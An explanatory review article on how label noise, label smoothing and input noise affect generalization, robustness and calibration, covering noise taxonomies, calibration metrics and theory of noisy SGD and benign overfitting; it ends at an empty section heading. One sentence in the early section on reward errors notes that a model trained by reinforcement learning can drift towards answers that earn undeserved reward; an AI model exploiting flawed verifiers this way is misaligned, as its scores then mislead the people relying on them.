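# When Label Noise and Imperfect Data Improve Model Robustness and Calibration

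## Kinds of data error and the measures of a better model

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a photograph of a dog labeled "cat" or an X-ray of a broken wrist labeled "healthy". Inputs can also contain errors, as can the scores that some models learn from instead of labels. Researchers mostly treat such errors as problems to fix. Under some conditions, though, errors that people add on purpose or knowingly leave in place produce a model that is more accurate on new cases, more reliable when its inputs degrade, or better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right.

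Engineers routinely add small errors to training labels, and they also pay to remove wrong labels. Label smoothing, a standard way of training classifiers, replaces each label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all the possible answers. A dog is then labelled mostly dog and very slightly cat, fish and everything else, so every label in the dataset is a little wrong. Careful labelling of a large dataset is expensive, as Toner and Storkey note in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024). *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of cleaning methods that delete suspect examples, often along with correct ones. Adding and removing errors do not conflict as goals, because errors differ in kind and a model can be better in more than one way.

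### Training, loss and memorization

In supervised learning a model receives pairs, each made of an input (an image, a sentence, a row of a table) and a label that gives the answer. A neural-network classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

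The model predicts the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training changes the network's parameters in small steps, one batch of examples at a time, to lower the average loss, which measures how far the output is from the label. The aim is a low average loss over everything the data source could produce, but the engineer can only compute the average over a finite sample. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give the main reasons why the sample misleads: it may be too small, it may contain annotation errors, and the model may be used in conditions unlike those the data came from.

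The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. So if a dog is mislabelled "cat" and the model rightly gives "cat" a probability of 1 percent, that one example adds as much to the total loss as about forty examples that the model gets right with 90 percent confidence. For a soft label, which is a target $q$ that spreads probability over several answers, the loss is $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$.

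A network can lower its loss on a wrong label in two ways. If the error correlates with something in the input, the network can learn the error as a rule. Otherwise, it can only store that particular example, which is called memorization. Large networks have enough capacity to fit even a dataset with randomly assigned labels. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives this as a main reason to worry about label noise. Regularization means changing training to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely.

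### Where errors sit, how long they last and what pattern they follow

Input errors leave the label alone and spoil what the model sees. For images, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, list sensor noise, blur, fog, compression and distortions of shape; for tables, missing values and mistakes of scale or unit. Label errors do the opposite. (In language-model training on plain text the division blurs, because each word is the label for the words before it and part of the input for the words after it.)

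Reward errors occur in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether an answer earns a reward, may pass a wrong solution or fail a right one. A reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them, may give the worse response a higher score. Its training data are also noisy, since annotators apply different criteria and, as Hanselle and colleagues point out, the same annotator may be inconsistent over time. The errors that the model being trained encounters depend on the answers it produces, so it can drift towards answers that earn undeserved reward.

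Errors also differ in how long they last. Resampled noise changes at every training step, while fixed noise stays in the dataset throughout training. Suppose that 10 percent of the labels in a set of pictures are wrong and training passes over the set a hundred times. With resampled noise, each picture has a wrong label on about ten of the hundred passes. With fixed noise, one picture in ten has the same wrong label on every pass. The share of wrong labels is the same in both cases, but only fixed noise gives the network consistent wrong labels that it can memorize.

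The remaining distinction is the pattern of the errors, and for labels there is a compact way to write it down. The label-noise matrix $T$ has one row for each true class and one column for each recorded class, and the entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ ends up with label $j$. (Some authors, Toner and Storkey among them, swap rows and columns.) Here are two invented matrices for dog, cat and fish, in that order:

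$$T_{\text{random}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.80&0.10&0.10\\0.10&0.80&0.10\\0.10&0.10&0.80\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{class}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.27&0.01\\0.27&0.72&0.01\\0.02&0.02&0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

If the three classes are equally common, 20 percent of the labels are wrong in both matrices. In the left one the errors are random, or "symmetric", meaning that every class has the same error rate and every wrong label is equally likely. In the right one the errors depend on the class. Dogs and cats are mislabeled as each other, while fish are rarely mislabeled. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a steady rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture.

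The chance of an error often also depends on the individual input. A blurry X-ray is more likely to be misdiagnosed than a sharp one. Islam and colleagues show a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until the fur, snout and ears disappear and only a silhouette remains, which could reasonably be labeled "cat". A single matrix can't describe this noise because each input $x$ has its own $T(x)$.

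The pattern of label errors can matter more than their number. If 60 percent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong but the errors are spread evenly, 40 percent of dog images are still labelled "dog" and less than 7 percent are given any other single label, so the correct label remains by far the most common. If all the errors go from each class to one neighbour, 60 percent of dog images are labelled "cat", and a classifier that matches its training labels as well as possible will call every dog a cat. Toner and Storkey use the term class-preserving for noise that leaves the most probable label unchanged at every input. A dataset with only 2 percent wrong labels can fail this condition if the wrong labels are exactly those of the low-contrast dogs. Such errors are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern in the inputs, and a model can therefore learn them as a rule.

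Many papers name these patterns with terms borrowed from the statistics of missing data, calling noise "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random", but the last two terms have no consistent meaning. In the older usage, which *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows, "at random" means that errors depend on the true class alone, and "not at random" means that they depend on the input too. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, instead calls input-dependent errors "at random" and keeps "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses. The blurry X-ray is therefore "not at random" in the older usage and "at random" in Diochnos's. Diochnos also separates noise from poisoning. In poisoning, an adversary picks which training examples to corrupt, whereas under noise, even malicious noise, chance determines which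 examples are open to corruption.

### Why two papers' noise rates may not match

Experimenters who want random label noise usually make it themselves, and they do so in two ways. Some pick a share $r$ of the examples and give each a label drawn uniformly from all $K$ classes. One draw in $K$ lands on the correct answer, so the flip rate, the share of labels that are actually wrong, is

$$\text{flip rate}=r\left(1-\frac1K\right)=\frac{r(K-1)}{K}$$

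Others draw only from the $K-1$ wrong classes, so the flip rate is $r$. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the procedure "symm-inc" when the draw includes the true label and "symm-exc" when it excludes it. Both are common. Song and colleagues define symmetric noise by the exclusive rule, *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) uses the inclusive rule, and Penso (2025) uses both in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, depending on context.

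With $r=0.4$, the inclusive rule makes 20 percent of labels wrong for two classes, 36 percent for ten and 39.6 percent for a hundred. The difference between the inclusive and exclusive rules is negligible with many classes, but it matters with few classes or high rates. At "90 percent noise" with ten classes, each label appears a tenth of the time under the exclusive rule, regardless of the picture, so the labels carry no information. Under the inclusive rule the flip rate is 81 percent, so the correct label appears 19 percent of the time and each wrong one 9 percent, which leaves a weak but usable signal.

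Converting everything to flip rates removes this discrepancy, but the effect of a given flip rate still depends on the number of classes. At 50 percent, the labels in a two-class problem are random, while in a ten-class problem with symmetric noise the correct label is still nine times as common as any single wrong one. The nominal rate also counts only the errors that the experimenter added, and the original labels may already have contained others. Song and colleagues put the error rate in some real datasets between 8 and 38.5 percent.

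### What "better" can mean

Generalization is performance on new cases from the same source as the training data, and it is most commonly measured by accuracy. Measuring it reliably requires correct test labels. Toner and Storkey give the example of eight pictures collected from the web and labelled as chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A classifier that tells dogs from muffins perfectly scores 50 percent against the recorded labels and 100 percent against the true ones. A model that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes would look better on that test set.

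Robustness can mean performance on any of three kinds of data: corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy pictures; inputs that an adversary has deliberately altered, typically with the small change that does the most harm; or data from another source, such as scans from a different hospital. A model can improve on one kind without improving on the others, so a claim of improved robustness is unclear without knowing which kind is meant. Researchers who study label noise also use "robust training" to mean a method that tolerates wrong labels, but a model trained this way may be as vulnerable to blur as any other.

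Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it with a weather forecast: of all the days with a 70 percent chance of rain, about 70 percent should be rainy. Formally, among predictions made with confidence $c$, a share $c$ should be correct, for every value of $c$. A finite test set rarely has many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so the standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups them into $M$ bins:

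$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the mean confidence in that bin. The weights are there because bins differ in size; without them, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a nearly empty bin would count as much as a full one. Take twenty invented predictions in three bins:

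| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 6 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident, with 95 percent average confidence but 80 percent accuracy.

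The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all twenty predictions go into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.68, the accuracy 0.60 and the ECE 0.08, because the slight underconfidence at the bottom cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. Fifteen bins of equal width are a common choice, for example in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023). Penso prefers bins with equal numbers of predictions, arguing that most of a well-trained network's predictions fall into the highest equal-width bins and leave the low ones almost empty. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins therefore mean very little.

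A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps to spot mistakes. For that, correct answers need to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with ties counting half. As an example, three invented models each answer the same ten questions and get seven right. Their ECE is calculated with the same three bins as before.

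| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Inverted | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Separated | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.12 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong. *Beyond ECE* (2026) also works through this case. The inverted model is worse because every wrong answer has a higher confidence than every right one, even though all ten predictions fall into the top bin, where the average confidence of 0.70 matches the accuracy exactly. The separated model has by far the largest ECE but ranks its errors perfectly. Rescaling confidences without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a training method can fix calibration without improving the ranking.

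The Brier score in the last column is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and ranking, which is why the separated model has the better score here.

Which property matters depends on the use. Penso notes that in medical imaging, a physician reviews the images on which the model has low confidence. A physician who checked the separated model's three least confident answers would find all three errors, but could check the inverted model's seven least confident answers and find none.

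## What theory says about training with noise

### Noisy inputs

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives the basic result about noisy inputs. Adding small random noise to the inputs, drawn anew each time an example is used, has the same effect as training on the clean inputs with an extra penalty on how strongly the network's output reacts to its input.

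Take a model with one input $x$, output $f(x)$ and target $t$, and let the loss be the squared error $\tfrac12(f(x)-t)^2$. At every step, add to $x$ a random number $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$. For small $\xi$, a Taylor expansion gives the output at the disturbed input:

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi f'(x)+\tfrac12\xi^2f''(x)$$

Now put this into the squared error and average over $\xi$. The terms with a single $\xi$ vanish because its mean is zero, and $\xi^2$ averages to $s^2$. Leaving out everything smaller than $s^2$, the average error is

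$$\tfrac12(f(x)-t)^2+\frac{s^2}{2}\Bigl[f'(x)^2+(f(x)-t)\,f''(x)\Bigr]$$

The term $f'(x)^2$ penalizes steep functions. The other term in the brackets is awkward because it can be negative, and Bishop's main step was to show that it has no effect at this order. Without added noise, the function that minimizes the average squared error returns, for each $x$, the mean of the targets found there. A little input noise shifts that best function by an amount of order $s^2$. Averaged over the targets, $f(x)-t$ is therefore also of order $s^2$, and its contribution to the error is of order $s^4$. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of one half on this term, which looks like a slip but changes nothing, since the term drops out.) With several inputs, each with its own independent noise of variance $s^2$, training minimizes

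$$\text{average error}+\frac{s^2}{2}\times\text{average of }\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

where $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes of $f$ with respect to each input. Gaussian noise is the usual choice, but the argument only uses the mean and the variance. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ the second derivative is zero, so the result is exact for noise of any size. The penalty is then $\tfrac{s^2}{2}\|w\|^2$, which statisticians know from ridge regression.

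Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy. For a two-class model with logit $a$ and predicted probability $p$, it is $\tfrac{s^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\|\nabla a\|^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when the model is 99 percent confident in either class. Input noise therefore flattens the logit mostly near the boundary between the classes.

The approximation fails when the noise is large compared with the distance over which the function bends. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) gives a description that also works for larger noise, in which the network in effect learns a blurred version of the target, averaged over the noise distribution. For example, if the correct answer is 1 inside a stripe 0.1 wide and 0 everywhere else, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the peak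 of the blurred target to about 0.08. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would then miss the whole stripe.

Bishop's result also assumes plenty of data and a model flexible enough to reach the mean target at every input. On a finite dataset, the penalty only measures slopes at the training inputs, and the function can still be steep between them. Reed and colleagues also point out that training must present each example many more times to average out the noise.

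### Label smoothing and random flips

For labels, the corresponding calculation is simpler and needs no approximation. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, label smoothing replaces the label $y$ with the soft label

$$q_k=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } k=y\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets. Since softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities $e^{z_i-z_j}$, this happens when the labelled class's logit is $\ln(0.91/0.01)=\ln 91\approx4.5$ above the others. With a hard label, the loss $-\log p_y$ keeps falling as the logit gap grows and never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to be more confident.

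Now suppose that the targets stay hard but the training program redraws each label at every step: with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a new label uniformly from all $K$ classes. The chance that class $k$ comes up is exactly $q_k$. If $\tilde y$ is the label that comes up, the average loss is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p_{\tilde y}\bigr]=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$$

which is the label-smoothing loss. The average gradients are equal as well. So label smoothing and resampled label noise are the same thing in expectation, and each smoothing strength has an equivalent flip rate of $\varepsilon(K-1)/K$.

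| Training labels | Equivalent flip rate | Target for labelled class | Target for each other class | Best logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 1 | 0 | Unbounded |
| Ten classes, smoothing 0.1 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.01 | ln 91 ≈ 4.5 |
| Two classes, smoothing 0.1 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | ln 19 ≈ 2.9 |
| Two classes, smoothing 0.2 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | ln 9 ≈ 2.2 |

In the last row, random flips make the best gap finite. At a gap of ln 9, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. A correct label then pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.1, and a flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. Correct labels are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel on average.

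The target confidence depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $K$, not on how often the model is right, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether smoothing will improve calibration on a given task.

### The drift towards flat minima

A large network usually has a huge number of parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, and they can differ greatly on new cases. Ordinary batch-by-batch training, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), stops at the first perfect fit it reaches because every example's gradient is zero there. Randomly flipping labels at every step, unlike using a fixed soft label, prevents the gradients from all vanishing, so the parameters keep moving and drift in a particular direction.

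A toy model with two parameters $u$ and $v$ shows why. Its output is the product $uv$, and there is one training target, 1. Every pair with $uv=1$ is a perfect fit, for example $(1,1)$ or $(4,\tfrac14)$. The curvature of the squared-error loss at such a point, added up over both parameters, is $u^2+v^2$. That is 2 at the first point and about 16 at the second, so the second lies in a much narrower valley. Let $\delta$ be the output minus the target at some step and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. Gradient descent replaces $u$ with $u-\eta\delta v$ and $v$ with $v-\eta\delta u$, and a line of algebra gives

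$$u_{\text{new}}^2-v_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2\delta^2)\,(u^2-v^2)$$

Every step with a nonzero error brings $u^2$ and $v^2$ closer together. Without noise, the errors die out and training may stop near $(4,\tfrac14)$. If each step adds $+1$ or $-1$ to the target at random, the errors never die out, and the parameters drift slowly towards the area near $(1,1)$, the flattest perfect fit. With a learning rate of 0.01, the difference between $u^2$ and $v^2$ takes roughly ten thousand steps to shrink to about a third of its initial size.

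In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved a general version for squared error and smooth models of any architecture. Their version replaces $u^2+v^2$ with the average, over the training examples, of the squared gradient of the model's output with respect to its parameters. A perfect fit is stable under label noise only if no nearby perfect fit has a lower average. Training first fits the data and then, much more slowly, moves through perfect fits towards simpler ones. In one simulation, Blanc and colleagues tried to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise, but test error fell to zero only with label noise. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) found the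 same contrast for products of several matrices.

The theorem of Blanc and colleagues covers only small movements around a perfect fit. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, followed the parameters over longer distances. They proved that SGD with label noise, started close to a perfect fit, comes near a stationary point of

$$L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

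where $L$ is the training loss without added noise, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise and $B$ the batch size. For small learning rates, $R$ is a quarter of the total curvature of the loss. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the weight of the penalty, and doubling the batch size halves it. The theorem also extends to two-class problems with random flips. (Damian and colleagues call that algorithm "SGD with label smoothing", although it draws actual flips.)

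They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, using a ResNet-18 network. They deliberately started from two bad solutions that classified every training picture correctly but only 76 and 48 percent of the test pictures. Ordinary SGD could not have left either solution. Training with a flip probability of 0.2 brought the first up to the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second to within 1 percent of it. The experiment shows that label noise can repair a bad start, but it did not clearly beat ordinary training from a random start in either case.

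Flatness may not be the whole explanation either. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) analysed a model with output $\sum_j v_j^2x_j$, where only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero and there are far fewer examples than parameters. Many flat solutions in this model generalize badly. Training with label noise still reaches the right one, because a random error in the label changes each $v_j$ by an amount proportional to $v_j$ itself. A parameter that rises by 10 percent and then falls by 10 percent ends up 1 percent lower. Parameters therefore shrink towards zero, where the noise no longer moves them, unless fitting the data keeps them large.

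HaoChen and colleagues proved that, with a suitable learning rate schedule, this process recovers the true coefficients even from a very large starting point. Gaussian noise added directly to the parameters has the same strength everywhere and fails to recover them. They saw a similar difference on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, when they trained a network with large batches, which lead to worse generalization than small ones. Label noise improved validation error by around 15 percent and Gaussian noise by around 2 percent. Here too, label noise brought the network back to the level of ordinary small-batch training.

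### A case where flips beat clean training

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger claim in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. They showed that a small network trained on a simple kind of data learns more from randomly flipped labels than from the correct ones.

Each input has two patches of $d$ numbers. One patch, chosen at random, holds the signal, which is a fixed vector $\mu$ for class $+1$ and $-\mu$ for class $-1$. The other holds Gaussian noise that is unrelated to the class and different for every example, like the background in a photo of an animal. All $n$ training labels are correct. The network applies the same filters to both patches, sets negative responses to zero, squares the positive ones and adds the results with fixed signs. Training changes only the filters.

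The algorithm is plain gradient descent, except that at every step it flips each training label with probability $\rho$, independently of the other labels. It computes the loss on the whole training set with these labels and takes one gradient step. The next step starts again from the correct labels.

Huang and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as $\text{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each number in the noise patch. This is roughly the length of the signal patch divided by the length of the noise patch. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their main assumptions are:

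- The signal is weak, with an SNR of at most $1/\sqrt n$. With 400 examples, the signal patch is at most about a twentieth as long as the noise patch.
- The dimension $d$ is at least $n^2$, and also at least $n\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$.
- The learning rate is small, and the random starting weights lie within a narrow range of sizes.
- The flip probability is below a small constant, so that the flips don't drown the signal, but above about $1/\sqrt{mn}$, where $m$ is the number of filters per class.

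Under these assumptions, plain gradient descent can reduce its training loss below any threshold, but its test error is still at least 0.24, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Gradient descent with flips never reaches a small training loss, but after enough steps its test error is at most $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$ for some constant $C$, which tends to zero as $d/n^2$ grows. Both statements hold with probability at least $1-d^{-1/4}$.

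This happens because the network learns the two patches at different speeds. All $n$ examples strengthen the same signal, while only one example strengthens each background. Early in training both grow exponentially, the signal at a rate proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$ and each background at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2d/n$. The ratio of the signal rate to the background rate is $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$, so when the signal is weak, the backgrounds grow faster. Plain gradient descent memorizes them, and as the loss falls to almost zero, the gradients shrink too, so the learned signal stays tiny.

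Label flips change training after the network starts to memorize. On an example the network already fits well, a correct label produces a small gradient, while a flipped label produces a large one in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues proved that this keeps the memorized part of each example near a constant level. Because the loss doesn't vanish, the signal continues to grow until it determines the output. This takes more steps than plain gradient descent needs to fit its training data.

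Their simulation used 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flip probability of 0.1. Plain gradient descent reached almost zero training loss but had poor test accuracy. With label flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Since 2,000 is far below $n^2=40{,}000$, the effect seems to hold in lower dimensions than the proof requires. Huang and colleagues also trained a deeper network, VGG-16, on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the images' fine detail. Training with label flips did better throughout, and its lead grew with the amount of noise.

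The theorem therefore proves an advantage over clean labels, but only when the inputs contain much more irrelevant variation than signal, and only in comparison with plain gradient descent without other regularization. It also doesn't show that ordinary label smoothing would do as well. Huang and colleagues note that label flips and smoothing agree in expectation, but that the randomness of the flips can still change how training proceeds.

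### What soft labels do to a linear classifier

Label smoothing without any randomness has its own theory. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, start from the fact that the smoothed loss splits into ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty on the logits:

$$-\sum_kq_k\log p_k=(1-\varepsilon)(-\log p_y)+\varepsilon\Bigl(\log\sum_ke^{z_k}-\frac1K\sum_kz_k\Bigr)$$

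The penalty is smallest when all logits are equal and grows as they move apart. The two parts together are smallest at a finite gap, which was ln 91 in the earlier example. Beck and colleagues show that many other convex penalties on the logits have similar effects, and their simulations mostly use a squared penalty instead of label smoothing.

Without a penalty, a linear classifier on separable data moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, and the few examples closest to the boundary determine where that is. A penalty also raises the loss for examples that are too far on the correct side, so training pushes every example towards the same target logit. The logits then form a tight cluster, an effect called logit clustering. A linear classifier generally can't put all examples exactly on the target, and the best compromise is the direction in which the logits vary least relative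 to their mean.

For Gaussian data, that direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a classification rule that weights features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Here $\mu$ points from the midpoint between the class means to one of them, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within a class. If two uncorrelated features separate the classes by the same distance but the second has four times the variance, it gets a quarter of the first's weight. For other data, the match is only approximate unless the loss is quadratic. The strength of the penalty affects the size of the weights but hardly affects their direction, and a linear classifier's accuracy depends only on direction. Beck and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to jump when a small penalty is added, then plateau as the penalty grows.

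They also show how a penalty can halve the number of examples needed. Suppose there are $N$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs, where one direction gives the class exactly and all the others are pure noise. If $d$ and $N$ are large and $d/N$ is above 1/2, a linear classifier can separate the examples whatever their labels are. Training without a penalty can then use the noise directions to widen the margin, and the classifier overfits. Any convex logit penalty raises the threshold for overfitting from 1/2 to 1. With 1,000 dimensions, perfect accuracy on new cases takes more than 2,000 examples without a penalty and more than 1,000 with one.

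The proof is short. A classifier that uses only the informative direction can make every logit equal its target, which gives the lowest possible loss. If $N>d$, there are more equations than unknown weights, and no other classifier achieves this loss. If $d>N$, other classifiers that also use noise directions achieve it too, and training ends up with one of them. Between the two thresholds, a weak penalty takes effect late, so the classifier first overfits and reaches perfect test accuracy only much later. This delay, known as grokking, grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero.

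The exact move from 1/2 to 1 requires the informative direction to have no noise, though Beck and colleagues argue that it holds approximately when there is little. With more noise in that direction, the penalty helps in some cases and hurts in others. Noise in the uninformative directions affects the accuracy of the unpenalized classifier but not the penalized one, so which is better depends on the amount of that noise. To check the theory on real data, they trained linear classifiers on features a ResNet-18 network had extracted from pictures of planes and cats. Accuracy jumped and then levelled off as predicted, and the penalized classifier performed much better when they scaled up the uninformative directions. The network was frozen, so the theory doesn't yet explain what smoothing does to features during training.

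### Why fixed errors are different

None of this theory shows that leaving mistakes in a dataset is useful. It covers flips that are resampled and soft labels that still favour the correct class. With two classes and a resampled flip rate of 10 percent, the expected loss on every example is lowest when the logit gap is ln 9 in favour of the correct answer. If the same 10 percent of labels are permanently wrong, the loss on each example keeps falling as the gap grows in favour of its given label, even when that label is wrong. A model that doesn't change has the same expected loss in both cases, but a large network can memorize the permanent errors and so fit every label.

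If each input occurred many times with independent label errors, the errors would average out, as they do in Bishop's large-data limit, but a typical dataset contains each input only once. The flat-minima theorems don't explain how training could avoid learning wrong labels either, because they describe drift among models that fit every recorded label perfectly, including any wrong ones.

Networks usually learn the correct pattern before they memorize wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed simple networks through 200 passes over data with fixed label errors. After five passes, the networks predicted the correct class for 96 percent of the corrupted examples when a fifth of the labels were corrupted, and for 83 percent when four fifths were. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth pass, then declined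 as the networks memorized the wrong labels. By the end, they had memorized 96 to 98 percent of those labels.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that training goes through the same two stages when the wrong labels are fixed. Their patch model is much like the one that Huang and colleagues used for resampled flips, but with a somewhat stronger signal. The network first learns the signal and predicts the true class even for the mislabelled examples. Later it memorizes the backgrounds of a constant share of those examples. If both classes have the same flip rate, the final test error is at least half that rate, so flipping 20 percent of the labels leads to a test error of at least 10 percent. Stopping at the end of the first stage avoids nearly all of this error.

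That lower bound depends on an unusual test set where every new input contains the background of some training example plus extra noise. A memorized background can therefore directly cause wrong predictions. If new inputs rarely resemble the memorized ones, the harm could be much smaller.

### Benign overfitting

The theory of benign overfitting describes when a model can memorize errors that stay fixed during training and still predict well. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) defines benign overfitting by three conditions: the model fits its training data perfectly, no model of its type could be perfect on new data, and the trained model is still close to the best possible.

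Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for a linear model with more parameters than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data exactly, and they studied the one with the smallest norm. They split the directions of the input space into $k$ directions with high variance and a long tail with low variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, the effective number of directions in the tail is

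$$R=\frac{\bigl(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

which is simply the number of tail directions if they all have equal variance. Up to constant factors, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac kn+\frac nR\right)$$

to the error on new cases. The model has to store $n$ random errors somewhere. If it can spread them thinly over many directions in which inputs hardly vary, they rarely affect a prediction. With 1,000 examples, 10 high-variance directions and 100,000 effective tail directions, the sum in brackets is 0.02. With 5,000 tail directions it is 0.21.

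"Benign" here means harmless. The extra error is never negative and grows in proportion to the noise variance, so the wrong labels never help and at best do almost no harm. This is a much weaker conclusion than the one about resampled flips, where the noise improves the model.

The best case also requires special conditions. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) extended the theory beyond linear models by proving that a two-layer network can fit noisy labels perfectly and still reach the best possible error rate. But most such proofs for neural networks need more input dimensions than examples, as Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*. They studied functions that pass exactly through noisy training data of fixed dimension. They proved that those close to the smoothest, by a standard measure of smoothness, have excess error that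 stays above a positive constant however much data there is. A smooth function that passes through a wrong value is also wrong in a small neighbourhood around it. More data make these neighbourhoods smaller but proportionally more numerous, so their total volume doesn't shrink.

Researchers use the term "tempered overfitting" for the case between harmless and ruinous overfitting, where the damage persists but stays limited. A simple example is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. If random errors affect 10 percent of otherwise clean labels and the data is very dense, the nearest point has a wrong label 10 percent of the time, so about 10 percent of new predictions are wrong.

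Experiments on real images suggest that overfitting in ordinary networks is often not benign. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) found that adding random labels to CIFAR-10 made overfitting harmful. The incorrect labels harmed wider networks less, which fits the theory's emphasis on spare dimensions. Stopping early avoided the overfitting in linear classifiers trained with 40 percent label noise.

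## Label smoothing and calibration: the experimental record

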